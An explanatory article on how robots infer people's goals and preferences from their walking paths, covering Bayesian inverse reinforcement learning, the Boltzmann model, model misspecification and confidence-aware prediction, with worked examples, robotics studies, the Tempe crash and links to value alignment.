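# How robots infer what people want from how they move, and what this means for value alignment

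## Why a robot has to guess what people want

Delivery robots, self-driving cars and household machines share space with people, and often have to infer what those people want from how they move. Engineers treat a person's movement as evidence about her objective, meaning a rule that scores situations and actions by how much she wants them. A robot with an estimate of that objective can predict where she will go next and keep out of her way. If it works for her, it can also act on the estimate. The technique comes from robotics and cognitive science, but some of its developers think it addresses a small version of the much larger problem of making artificial intelligence pursue what people actually want.

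*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case in which a small four-rotor drone has to cross a room while a person walks through it. The flying space is 3.66 metres along each side and 2 metres high. The drone moves at up to 0.25 metres per second, and the person either stands still or walks at about 1 metre per second. She expects the drone to avoid her and does not react to it, so the drone alone must keep a safe distance. It has to stay out of a square 30 centimetres wide around her, at any altitude.

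At these speeds the drone needs almost 15 seconds to cross the room and she needs less than 4, so the drone cannot wait to see where she goes and then dodge. It also cannot guard against everything she might do, because from the middle of the room she could reach any wall within two seconds. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, describes a comparison in which a robot planning for the worst case has to leave the environment entirely.

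The drone can cross only if it assumes something about what she wants. If she is taking the shortest route to the door, most of the floor is free, and the drone can choose a path that keeps the estimated chance of a collision under a set limit. Fisac and colleagues used 1 per cent. That estimate depends on what the drone assumes, and she may instead be stepping around a coffee spill that the drone has not registered, looking for something she has lost, or pacing while on the phone.

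### The terms of the guess

A *state* is the smallest set of variables that describes the situation well enough to predict what happens next. For the walker, it is her two coordinates on the floor. An *action* is what she does next, here a step in some direction. Her *objective* scores states and actions, and it contains parameters, written θ, that the robot does not know. In the drone's model, θ is her destination and every metre she walks lowers her score, so her best option is to walk straight there. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The robot models a person with a policy that gives each possible action a probability. Control engineers write "control input" instead of "action", and they minimise a "cost" where AI researchers maximise a "reward", but the mathematics is otherwise the same.

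Researchers call the estimation of an objective from observed behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Many versions of it rely on *Bayes' rule*, which gives the probability of each candidate θ after the robot has seen the person take action u in state x:

P(θ | x, u) = P(u | x, θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(u | x, θ′) · P(θ′)

The denominator sums over all the candidates θ′. Suppose the drone starts with even odds on two destinations, a door and a desk. The person then takes a step that she would take 80 per cent of the time if bound for the door and 20 per cent of the time if bound for the desk. Multiplying each figure by one half gives 0.40 and 0.10, and dividing 0.40 by their sum gives the door a probability of 0.80. A second step of the same kind raises it to 0.94. Fisac and colleagues take the step probabilities from the Boltzmann model, the assumption that a person chooses better actions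 exponentially more often than worse ones.

The door and the desk make up the drone's *hypothesis space*, the set of objectives it can consider. Now suppose that she is walking to a window, which is not in the set. A person heading for the door would take the step she takes 5 per cent of the time, and a person heading for the desk 1 per cent. If the drone starts again from even odds, the products are 0.025 and 0.005, and the probability of the door is 0.83. The drone is now slightly surer of the door than it was after one step from someone who really was going there. This happens because dividing by the sum keeps only the ratio of the two products and discards how poorly both hypotheses predicted her step.

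This is *misspecification*: the person's true objective, or her way of choosing, lies outside what the robot's model can represent. In the window example, the model is missing her objective. In the coffee spill, the drone may have the right destination but be wrong about how she will get there. Bajcsy argues that even methods that track uncertainty over objectives only compare hypotheses with one another, without checking whether any of them is correct.

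### Bystanders and users

The walker in the room is a *bystander*, a person the robot must predict and avoid but does not work for. Studies of robots in public places usually use the same word, and *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video analysis of encounters with robots in transit spaces, also uses the more exact phrase "incidentally co-present persons". A *user* is a person whose objective the robot is supposed to pursue. A robot may run the same inference on both, but it uses the bystander's predicted objective to keep clear of them and adopts the user's objective as its own.

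A wrong prediction about a bystander can be fatal. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running an automated driving system developed by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at about 45 miles per hour. It classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then its design ruled out emergency braking and left the response to the human operator, who was looking down towards her phone.

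According to Streetsblog USA (2019), the Board's documents linked the failure to predict her goal to the lack of a crosswalk where she was crossing. Fortune (2019) quotes a statement in the same documents that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", so the true case was missing from the hypothesis space. The Board named the operator's distraction, rather than this gap, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

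Bajcsy describes a household cleaning task in which a robot consistently misinterpreted a person's feedback. It learned to move coffee mugs at an angle, and the coffee spilled. In her account, when a person cares about some aspect of the task that the robot cannot represent, the robot attributes the feedback to something it can represent and learns the wrong lesson.

Spilled coffee is trivial compared with a death, but the household robot's error is more fundamental because it affects what the robot is trying to do. The drone can be wrong about why the walker is crossing the room as long as it correctly predicts where she will be. If it mistakes a coat stand beside the door for her destination, its path around her will hardly change. A household robot with the wrong objective will keep working towards it until its estimate changes, even if it predicts its user's next movement perfectly. A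 robot that is unsure about a bystander can give her more room, but keeping away from a user doesn't help the robot do what she wants done, such as washing the mugs.

### Injury, speed and collisions that cannot be undone

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, note that attacks on AI models without bodies typically produce harmful text or images, while attacks on robots can cause property damage and bodily injury. The same difference applies to mistakes that no attacker caused. A person can usually read a chatbot's bad answer and discard it before anything happens, but a robot that guesses wrong about a pedestrian is already moving based on that guess.

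A slow, light robot can also hurt people. *“배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고* (이, 2026), a Korean newspaper report, describes the claims of a cyclist in Jersey City, New Jersey. He says that a delivery robot cut in front of him in October 2025 and that he went over his handlebars, suffering a concussion and a broken collarbone. The robot's top speed is 8 kilometres per hour. He plans to sue its manufacturer, Avride, which has acknowledged the accident but has not discussed the details. According to Avride's website, sensors stop the robot at once when something unexpected appears in its path. Such a stop does much less for someone who is about to run into the robot than for someone the robot is about to hit. To avoid the cyclist, the robot would have to predict some seconds earlier where he was going.

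A robot often has little time to guess what a person wants. In the Tempe crash, only a few seconds passed between detection and impact, and most of that time was gone before the system recognised the danger. Fisac and colleagues recorded their walkers' positions about 235 times a second, and a controller adjusted the simulated drone 100 times a second. At that pace the robot has no opportunity to ask the walker where she is going, and even an accurate inference is useless if it can't keep up with her steps. Further evidence will eventually correct a wrong estimate, but the correction may come after the estimate has already caused a collision.

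### Value alignment, near and far

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) uses the term *value alignment* for the problem of making the objectives of intelligent systems match those of their human users. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as ensuring that an agent's objectives correspond to the true intentions of its human partners. By either definition, the case of the drone and the walker hardly raises an alignment problem, because the drone's objective is to reach its target without hitting her, and the target doesn't depend on what she wants.

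In their 2017 paper, Fisac and colleagues describe two challenges that they consider "inherently coupled". In the short term, robots that enter human environments will have to assess their users' intentions and preferences, both to help them and to avoid failures of coordination. In the long term, whether advanced and highly autonomous AI benefits people will depend on its ability to learn human values and objectives correctly. They predict that improving robots' ability to understand and coordinate with their users will inform solutions to the general value alignment problem. Their approach builds on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a two-player game in which a human and a robot share an objective that only the human knows.

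The coupling is a conjecture, and the paper's demonstration, a simulated kitchen with a handful of recipes, cannot establish it. There are also reasons to doubt it. A walker has few plausible destinations, the forecast covers a few seconds, and her next steps soon expose a bad prediction. An AI system acting on someone's broader wishes may get no such check for months. The conjecture also concerns users, so success at avoiding bystanders supports it only to the extent that both cases involve the same inference. Misspecification seems more likely to carry over from predicting movement to inferring broader wishes, because a system that cannot represent the right answer will have trouble with either task.

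Researchers are still interested in the connection between robotics and alignment. Sinha and colleagues invite the AI safety and alignment community to work on robots, arguing that "the safety of bits cannot be separated from the safety of atoms". Their argument supports joining the two fields, but whether lessons from one will solve problems in the other has yet to be tested against what robots have managed and failed to infer.

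### Goals, preferences and values

The word "value" in value alignment can mean several things. In the 2017 kitchen, the unknown objective is the recipe the person has in mind, soup or salad, which most people would call a goal. An objective may contain goals, preferences and values. A *goal* is where she is going. A *preference* is how she would like to get there, including how close a robot may come to her. A *value*, as used from here on, is what she would endorse on reflection. The robotics literature rarely distinguishes values from the other two, and its formulas do not require it to, because θ can stand for any of them.

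Walking is good evidence about people's goals. Each step a person takes towards a door makes it more probable that they want to reach it, as long as the door is one of the goals the robot considers possible.

A person's movement is patchy evidence of her preferences. Bajcsy shows two routes through the same bookstore from the same starting point, one for a person who cares mainly about reaching her goal and one for a person who wants to stay far from obstacles. A robot that saw the whole route could tell these people apart. In an empty hall, both would walk the same line, so the robot couldn't learn which preference each had. The same detour could also come from a dislike of tight gaps or from a puddle on the floor.

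How close a robot may come to a person is even harder to infer, because watching her walk with no robot nearby gives no evidence about it. The drone's model leaves this preference out by assuming that she does not react to the drone. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), a person states the preference in words, and the robot turns it into a weight on distance from people, separate from the weight on an efficient route. In the robot trials, activating the distance preference produced the largest average distance from people in every environment.

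A person's movements can reveal a goal without revealing their values. If a woman hurries through a station and cuts across the path of a man on crutches, an observer can infer that she wants to catch a train. But her trajectory doesn't show whether she would defend what she did or regret it, because two people who would judge it in opposite ways could have walked exactly the same line. A walking path is geometry, and Sinha and colleagues make the related point that a robot cannot easily infer common-sense safety rules, such as not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, from geometry alone.

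Tsoi and colleagues also argue that people's objectives are not static, and that their expectations and values keep changing in response to what the machine does. Their evidence is preliminary. Students drove a four-legged robot around obstacles under instructions to make it appear either competent or incompetent, and observers who did not know the instructions rated its competence. The ratings matched the instructions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69. A robot's movements can evidently change what people think of the robot, but the experiment did not test the much larger claim that they also change what people value.

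## Inferring an objective from a walking path

To apply Bayes' rule, the drone needs the probability of each step under each candidate objective, which it gets from the Boltzmann model. Many times a second, it measures the walker's position, works out which action she took, calculates how probable that action is under each objective, updates its belief and predicts where she will be next.

### From positions to actions

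The inference needs a person's actions, but sensors provide positions. Fisac and colleagues recover each action by running their model of movement backwards. If a position plus a step gives the next position, subtracting the first position from the second gives the step. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that this works only if the positions alone determine the action, a requirement they say earlier papers left unstated. This requirement holds for a walker whose actions consist of a speed and a heading.

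Small errors in a person's measured position can cause large errors in the inferred action. Lu and colleagues tracked people with a camera at 30 frames a second, and someone walking at 1 metre per second moves only about 3 centimetres between frames. If the camera misplaces her by that much, the inferred step can point the wrong way. Comparing positions half a second apart gives a steadier estimate but delays the robot's evidence. Fisac and colleagues used an infrared motion-capture system, and they acknowledge that a more realistic setting would need a different system, such as lidar.

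### The Boltzmann formula

The robot scores the recovered action with this formula:

P(u | x; β, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(x, u; θ))

As before, x is the person's state, u is an action and θ is the unknown part of her objective. Q(x, u; θ) is the best total score she can still achieve if she starts with u. The exponential function, exp, turns every score into a positive number. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot gets probabilities by dividing each of these numbers by their sum over all the actions she could take. P(u | x; β, θ) is the probability that she takes action u in state x, given β and θ.

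The coefficient β controls how closely her choices follow the scores. An action that scores one point more than another is e^β times as likely, which is about 2.7 times when β is 1 and about 20 times when β is 3. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and when β is large, she almost always takes the highest-scoring one. Fisac and colleagues treat β as model confidence and have the robot estimate it while she walks, but the formula also works with a fixed value.

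### One step east

Suppose a person stands at (0, 0) in a room with two candidate goals, A at (4, 0) and B at (0, 4). She moves one unit at a time, north, south, east or west. The score Q of each step is the negative of the sum of its length and the straight-line distance then left to the goal. Fisac and colleagues score the drone's walker the same way. β is 1. If her goal is A, a step east leaves 3 units, so its score is −1 − 3 = −4. A step north leaves √17, or about 4.12 units, so its score is about −5.12.

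| Step | Q if she wants A | Probability if she wants A | Probability if she wants B |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | −4.00 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| North | −5.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| South | −5.12 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| West | −6.00 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The exponential of −4 is 0.0183, and the exponentials of all four scores add up to 0.0327. Dividing the first by the second gives the 0.56 in the top row.

She steps east. If the robot began with even odds, Bayes' rule raises its belief in A to about 75 per cent. A second step east would raise it to 92 per cent.

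The strength of this evidence depends on β. When β is 3, a step east has a probability of 93 per cent under A and 3 per cent under B, so a single step raises the robot's belief in A from 50 to 97 per cent. When β is 0, the belief stays at 50 per cent however far she walks. The robot also learns from steps that take her away from both goals. A step south raises its belief in A to 71 per cent, because south is an even worse choice for someone who wants B.

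The score penalises distance but not time. If she could also stand still, an option the table leaves out, she would walk no distance and have 4 units left, for a score of −4, the same as a step east. Under this formula, someone heading for A is therefore as likely to stop as to take the best step towards it.

### A map of where she may be next

After the first step she is at (1, 0), and the robot assigns a probability of about 75 per cent to A and about 25 per cent to B. To predict her next position, it recalculates the four step probabilities from there for each goal, then averages them, weighted by the probability of each goal. She has a 46 per cent chance of moving to (2, 0), 27 per cent of moving to (1, 1), 15 per cent of moving to (1, −1) and 12 per cent of returning to (0, 0). Half of the 27 per cent comes from B, even though the robot assigns B a much lower probability than A.

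For predictions further ahead, the robot applies the same calculation to its own output, separately for each goal:

P(x′) = Σ P(x′ | x, u) · P(u | x; β, θ) · P(x)

P(x) is the chance that she is at x at one moment, and P(x′) is the chance that she is at x′ one step later. The sum runs over every position x and action u. P(x′ | x, u) is 1 if action u leads from x to x′ and 0 otherwise. Two steps ahead she could be in any of nine places, and the most likely, (3, 0), has a probability of only about 25 per cent. The chance that she is back at (1, 0) is more than one in six, which would be odd for a real pedestrian and shows how erratic a walker with β = 1 is in this room. The calculation produces an occupancy map, a grid of the floor that gives the probability that she is in each cell at each future moment.

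A full map takes time to compute because the robot has to go through every goal, every value of β and every action at every step. Lu and colleagues replace the exact sum with 8,192 simulated walkers. For each walker, the robot draws a goal and a value of β from its current belief and simulates random steps according to the Boltzmann formula. It then counts how many walkers land in each cell. Predicting ten steps for one person took 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor. A plain version of the same program took about 2.5 seconds on an ordinary processor, long enough for a pedestrian to walk more than 3 metres.

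The maps can still be too conservative. When Lu and colleagues put several people in the room, the predictions filled most of the free floor and left the robot little space to move. They solved this by ruling out fast steps for anyone the camera showed standing still.

### Learning weights from recorded paths

A destination is a thin description of what a pedestrian wants. She may also care about how far she walks, how close she comes to walls and how much room she leaves for strangers. To represent this, researchers make θ a list of weights, one for each measurable *feature* of a path. The cost of a path is the weighted sum θ · f, where f is the list of feature values, and people choose cheaper paths exponentially more often:

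P(path) ∝ exp(−θ · f(path))

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) developed this approach for real navigation and driving data, which are noisy and record imperfect behaviour. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) applied it to people on foot. The researchers learned a cost function from features of the environment, so that a robot could predict movement after someone had rearranged the room, or in a different building. The robot then planned paths that balanced its own travel time against disruption to pedestrians. The paper reports a measurable improvement from this approach.

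These models treated each person separately. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) modelled the paths of everyone in an encounter together, because people make way for each other. The model's features were travel time, speed, acceleration, closeness to other people and closeness to obstacles. The closeness features add up one divided by the squared distance over the whole path, so a moment spent half a metre from someone adds four times as much as a moment a metre away. Separate weights covered choices such as which side to pass on and whether to cut through a group.

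To learn the weights, Kretzschmar and colleagues compare the average of each feature over the recorded paths with its average over paths that the model generates using its current weights. If the simulated people come closer to each other than the real ones did, the algorithm raises the weight on closeness and repeats the comparison. It stops when the averages match.

They used two sets of recordings. For the first, four people spent an hour walking between numbered spots in an area of about 11 by 8 metres. At each spot they had to read and memorise newspaper articles, which kept their minds off how they were walking. At a signal they all set off at once and got in each other's way, which produced 81 interactions. The second set contained 71 interactions from 12 minutes at a hotel entrance. On recordings held back from training, the method predicted positions up to four seconds ahead more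 accurately than three alternatives.

Kretzschmar and colleagues also showed ten people animations of real and simulated pedestrians. The viewers judged 79 per cent of the real pedestrians to be human, and 68 per cent of those simulated by the researchers' model. They judged 35 per cent to be human when the simulation used the *social force model*, an older method that treats pedestrians as particles pulled towards their goals and pushed away from obstacles.

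Both results are about imitation, and the walkers were not asked in either test what they cared about. In the accuracy tests, every method also received each person's final position as the goal, so the comparison covered how people get somewhere but not the harder task of guessing where they are going.

For cases where the goal is unknown, the method updates its belief as follows:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) · Z(now, goal) / Z(start, goal)

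Z(a, b) is the sum of exp(−cost) over all paths from a to b, so it is large when b can be reached from a at low cost. The belief in a goal grows when the person has moved to a place from which the goal can be reached at lower cost than from her starting point. The cost of the path she has already walked is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, and the belief is the same whether she wandered to her present position or walked straight there. A goal missing from the list would mislead this method, just as the window misled the drone.

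Kretzschmar and colleagues then used the learned model to control a robotic wheelchair. The wheelchair predicted the most likely joint movement of itself and everyone nearby, then followed its own part of that prediction. Weights learned from watching bystanders thus became the robot's own objective, although none of those bystanders was its user. The researchers recognised that copying pedestrians may not always be desirable, and also let an operator teach the robot by driving it remotely.

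### Prediction methods in 2025 and 2026

Lu and colleagues divide current methods into three families. Rule-based methods include the social force model and approaches from game theory, in which each person's best move depends on everyone else's. Data-driven methods learn from recorded trajectories. They include inverse reinforcement learning and several kinds of neural network, such as transformers and diffusion models, which are also used in many text and image generators. The third family is Bayesian inference, which the drone uses. It needs no recorded paths, only a list of possible destinations.

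They prefer the third family, and they object that large neural networks can be too slow for real-time use and too opaque for safety-critical situations. Their robot drove at up to 1.1 metres per second, more than four times the drone's speed. They tested the system with up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. The robot had near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people, and some of the paths it predicted passed through obstacles.

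Many neural networks predict a person's likely next positions directly from her recent ones, without estimating any objective. This matters for how much to read into θ, because a model can predict people well without representing what they want. Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, still estimate an objective, but they replace the weighted sum with a neural network trained on a large set of pedestrian paths. Such a network can represent objectives that no weighted sum can, but it has no single number for how much a pedestrian minds being close to a stranger.

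### How much she cares, and how consistently she chooses

Even a simple weighted sum is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose a pedestrian can choose between a 10-metre route that passes close to two strangers and a 12-metre route that passes nobody. If each metre adds 1 point to a route's penalty and each close pass adds 1.5, the short route totals 13 points and the long one 12. With β at 1, she takes the long route 73 per cent of the time.

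If we double both weights and halve β, the routes' costs become 26 and 24. The gap grows from 1 point to 2, but the formula multiplies it by 0.5 instead of 1, so she still takes the long route 73 per cent of the time. The same holds for every set of routes, because the formula uses only the product of β and the weights. A person who cares a lot and chooses carelessly therefore behaves exactly like one who cares half as much and chooses twice as consistently, and no number of recorded walks can distinguish them.

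This applies only when θ is a list of weights. In the two-goal room, θ is a position, so doubling it would move A from (4, 0) to (8, 0) and change the predictions.

Researchers avoid the problem by adopting a convention. Kretzschmar and colleagues leave β out of their formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, so the weights also reflect any inconsistency in people's behaviour. Fisac and colleagues instead fix the penalty for walking at one point per metre and let β vary. Their β therefore depends on the unit of length, and a value of 1 would become about 0.3 if the penalty were one point per foot.

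The ratio between the weights is the same under any such convention. Under either description, the pedestrian will walk 1.5 metres further to avoid one close pass, and for many purposes that is all a robot needs to know about her. But if a household robot has two users who want different things, it can't work out from these ratios which of them cares more. More generally, many combinations of an objective and a way of choosing lead to the same behaviour, and the ambiguity of scale is the mildest case of this problem.

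### What justifies the formula

The Boltzmann formula has three main justifications, which give very different support to the idea that θ is something a person wants. The slides for Bajcsy's (2019) workshop talk, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, credit the formula to work from all three traditions: the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of choice, a 2007 study of goal inference by Chris Baker and colleagues, and the 2008 work on maximum entropy.

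Luce's rule gives each option a positive strength and makes the probability of choosing it equal to its share of the total strength. The Boltzmann formula is Luce's rule with strength exp(βQ). The formula alone reveals little about preferences, because any positive strength can be written as an exponential. An observer who knew only how often a woman took each route could take the logarithms of those frequencies and call them her scores. The scores would reproduce the frequencies exactly, even if she chose her routes out of habit.

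The rule's one substantive assumption is that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, and this causes trouble with paths. *LESS is More* (2020) points out that the probability the Boltzmann model gives to any path depends heavily on the alternatives. In the two-goal room, suppose an engineer adds a fifth step almost identical to the step east. For someone who wants A, the predicted chance of going roughly east rises from 56 to 72 per cent, although nothing about her has changed. An open floor offers countless near-identical paths, so some of what looks like a pedestrian's preference may come from how the engineer listed her options.

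The maximum entropy argument starts from the averages in the recorded paths. Many probability distributions match these averages, and the principle selects the one with the highest *entropy*, meaning the one that is as spread out as the averages allow and so adds no further assumptions. Kretzschmar and colleagues show that this distribution has the form exp(−θ · f), and that its weights θ are also the ones that make the recorded paths most probable within that form. In the derivation, the weights are only the numbers that make the averages match. The same mathematics would work for leaves blowing across a courtyard, which have no preferences. The argument is therefore a good reason to use the formula to predict people, but it does not justify reading θ as a preference. Kretzschmar and colleagues say only that the weighted sum "can be interpreted as a cost function".

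Research on goal inference comes closest to supporting that reading, because its models assume a person who has a goal and plans how to reach it. Baker and colleagues compared their models with the judgements of people who watched a figure move and inferred where it was going. Agreement between the two is evidence of how observers interpret movement, but only indirect evidence of what the moving person has in mind. That indirect evidence is fairly convincing for destinations, because the walker eventually arrives somewhere and shows whether the guess was right, but no comparable event confirms how much weight the walker gives to keeping clear of strangers.

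The best available test of a weight is whether it still predicts behaviour when the surroundings change. Someone who walks further to avoid squeezing past people in a hotel should do something similar in a station, and Ziebart and colleagues designed their pedestrian model to transfer between environments in this way. A weight that passes this test reflects more than the layout of one room, but it may still reflect a habit or convention rather than something the person wants. For example, the weight that Kretzschmar and colleagues use for passing on the left or the right can capture what they call cultural preferences, yet a person may keep right only because everyone around her does. A robot that only has to avoid her can use the weight without knowing why she keeps right. But if the robot works for her and treats the weight as something she wants, it may keep to the right of an empty corridor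 even when that takes longer.

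## Noticing that a person does not fit the model

Suppose the walker is in the two-goal room, with A four units to her east and B four units to her north, and she first steps west. The step takes her farther from A and slightly farther from B. With β at 1, she would take it 8 per cent of the time if she wanted A and 18 per cent of the time if she wanted B, so a robot that started with even odds now gives B a probability of about 71 per cent. With β at 10, the same step raises that probability to over 99.9 per cent.

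The robot has almost no basis for that near-certainty. When β is 10, a person who wants B steps west about once in 75,000 times, and a person who wants A about once in 500 million. The step is very improbable under both hypotheses, yet it has convinced the robot of one of them. If she takes a second step west, the robot becomes even more certain that she wants B. Applying Bayes' rule led the drone to the same kind of error about the window, but a much smaller one.

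Because of this belief, the robot expects her next step to be north with a probability of more than 99.9 per cent, so it treats the floor to her west as free. If she is heading for a door on that side, the robot may plan a path that crosses hers. Engineers could avoid this by setting β permanently low, but then the robot would treat someone walking directly to A as though she might turn at any moment.

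### Treating β as an unknown

In their 2018 paper, Fisac and colleagues have the robot estimate β from the person's movements instead of fixing it in advance. β is traditionally called the rationality coefficient, which implies that a person with a β of 0 is irrational. The researchers prefer what they call a more pragmatic interpretation, in which β measures how well the robot's model explains the person's motion. Someone who steps west may have a good reason for it, in which case a low β shows a fault in the model rather than in her. They therefore call β *model confidence*, which is also known as "situational confidence".

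The simplest version allows β to be either 0, which means she walks at random, or 1, which means she follows the model as before. Suppose the robot gives each value a probability of one half and still assigns equal probabilities to A and B. A step west has a probability of 25 per cent if she is walking at random and 13 per cent if β is 1, which is the average of the figures for A and B. After she steps west, the probability that she is walking at random therefore rises to about 66 per cent (0.25 / (0.25 + 0.13)). A second step west raises it to 79 per cent. If her first step had been east, it would have fallen to 40 per cent.

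The robot's forecast changes accordingly. After one step west, it gives these probabilities for her next step:

| Next step | β fixed at 1 | β fixed at 10 | β inferred (0 or 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 44% | over 99.9% | 31% |
| East | 33% | 0.04% | 28% |
| West | 13% | under 0.001% | 21% |
| South | 11% | under 0.001% | 20% |

With inferred β, the robot still leans towards north, but it has stopped treating any direction as safe.

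Bayes' rule still only compares the hypotheses on a list, but the list now includes random walking. Random walking gives every step a modest probability, so the robot can judge the other hypotheses against it. When a person does not fit the model, a more precise model loses this comparison sooner. With β at 10 instead of 1, the single step west would have raised the probability of random walking to over 99.99 per cent.

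### Estimating the goal and β together

A surprising step can mean that the robot has the wrong goal or that its whole model fits badly. To separate the two, the robot updates its belief about every pair of β and θ:

P(β, θ | x, u) = P(u | x; β, θ) · P(β, θ) / Σ P(u | x; β′, θ′) · P(β′, θ′)

This is the earlier rule with pairs in place of single objectives, summed over all the pairs. After the step west, the robot assigns a probability of 66 per cent to random walking, 24 per cent to B with β at 1, and 10 per cent to A with β at 1. Random walking fits both goals equally well, so its 66 per cent is split evenly between them. The robot's overall belief in B is then 57 per cent, well below the 71 per cent it reached with β fixed at 1.

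A step north shows the value of the joint update most clearly. If the robot considered only goal A, the step would raise the probability that she is walking randomly from 50 to 58 per cent. If it also considered goal B, the same step would lower that probability to 40 per cent, because B explains the step well. The robot's confidence in its model should fall only when every goal on its list explains her movement badly.

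β can be any number from 0 upwards, and the robot has to finish each update before the next measurement arrives. Fisac and colleagues therefore use only about ten values, spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that each is a fixed multiple of the one before. Ten values running from 0.05 to 10, for instance, would each be about 1.8 times the last. That is enough to cover both near-random and near-perfect walkers, and the researchers report that such a short list already does significantly better than a fixed β.

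The robot also allows for a person who changes her behaviour halfway across the room. Between measurements, it moves its belief about β slightly back towards equal odds, which gives older observations less weight. Suppose she has walked so predictably that the probability of random walking is one in a million. She then begins to pace about on the phone, and each step is twice as probable under random walking as under the model. Without this adjustment, the robot needs 20 such steps before it considers random walking more likely than not. If it moves a tenth of the way back to even odds after every step, it needs only 4. The drawback is that the robot can never become completely confident that a person fits the model.

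The joint update works when the robot can list the candidates for θ. When it can't, Fisac and colleagues suggest keeping a single running estimate of θ and updating only β. The drone does this for walking speed by averaging the person's recent speeds. They also suggest re-estimating θ when β drops. They do not rely on re-estimating the model alone, because a robot has limited sensing and little data about the person in front of it. A model rebuilt from the person's last few steps may fit those steps closely but predict the next ones badly.

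### Replaying 48 walks

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three environments. They replayed each walk while a simulated drone flew to a target through the same space. They compared inferring β with fixing it at 0.05, where the robot hardly relies on its model of the person, and at 10, where it relies on the model whatever the person does. For each flight they measured the drone's smallest horizontal distance from the person, as a proxy for safety, and its travel time.

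In the first environment, the robot's model was complete, and people walked in a straight line to a goal in the model. The second added a coffee spill, which people walked around but the robot's model did not include. In the third, people walked in a triangle, to two goals in the model and then back to their starting point, which the model did not include as a goal.

| Environment | Smallest distance from the person | Drone's travel time |
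|---|---|---|
| Complete model | Similar for all three methods | Similar for all three methods |
| Unseen coffee spill | Larger with inferred β than with either fixed value | Shorter with inferred β than with either fixed value |
| Unknown goal | Similar for all three methods | Several seconds shorter with inferred β than with either fixed value |

When the model was complete, inferring β did no harm, even though the robot started out unsure and had to gain confidence as the person walked. The researchers expected the low-confidence robot to be slower here, but it performed about as well as the others.

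The coffee spill gives the best evidence for the method, because the drone that inferred β both stayed farther from the person and arrived sooner. The high-confidence drone came too close because it kept expecting her to walk through the spill. The low-confidence drone also came closer than the one that inferred β, possibly because a forecast spread over the whole floor puts very little probability on any one place. The square that the drone must avoid covers about 0.7 per cent of this floor. If she were equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of finding her in a given square could fall below the drone's 1 per cent limit, and its uncertainty would then stop it from avoiding any particular place.

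The result with the unknown goal is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Fisac and colleagues conclude that inferring β gives safer and more efficient flights with unseen obstacles or unknown goals, but their distance measurements support "safer" only for the spill. With the unknown goal, the drone saved time without flying closer to the person, which is useful but doesn't show that the flight was safer.

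The comparison has other limits. Both fixed values are extremes, as the researchers acknowledge, and a fixed β somewhere in between might have done nearly as well. The paper shows its results as box plots without average distances, so readers can see which method did better but can only estimate by how much. The drone existed only in simulation, so the people in the recordings could not react to it. That matches the model's assumption that people ignore the robot, but someone near a real drone might have stepped aside or stopped to stare at it. The researchers also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration.

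### Several people at once

According to Lu and colleagues, earlier demonstrations of this approach used slow robots and at most two people because the full calculation took so long. Their 8,192 simulated walkers take much less time to compute and also reflect the robot's uncertainty about its model. If the robot gives a low β a probability of one half, about half of the walkers wander in all directions while the rest head for a goal. The robot can produce about 125 such forecasts a second for one person. In the trials, it produced 11 a second with five people and 21 candidate goals, and 45 a second with two people, 8 goals and a more demanding controller. Both rates were still faster than the robot's own planning.

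Speed did not keep the robot from being too cautious. When β is low, meaning the robot has little confidence in its model of a person, its forecast of where that person will go covers more of the floor. This adds to the crowding that led the researchers to rule out fast steps for people who were standing still. They gave those steps a score of minus infinity, which makes their probability zero at any β above 0. If a person standing at a shelf suddenly strides off, the forecast therefore excludes that movement until the camera registers it. Ruling out fast steps gave the robot room to move again, but it relied on an assumption that low confidence cannot override, even though inferring β was meant to protect the robot from such assumptions.

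Another design choice makes the robot less cautious. When the planner in the five-person trials could not find a collision-free path within a tenth of a second, the robot kept following its previous path. A planner is most likely to fail when the forecasts cover most of the floor, and the robot would then be following a path planned before it became unsure.

Lu and colleagues attribute the forecasts that ran through obstacles to how they scored people's actions. In their example, the score depends on the straight-line distance to the goal and does not account for a table in the way. A person who walked around the table would then seem to fit the model poorly, and the robot would lose confidence in her even though its own score was at fault.

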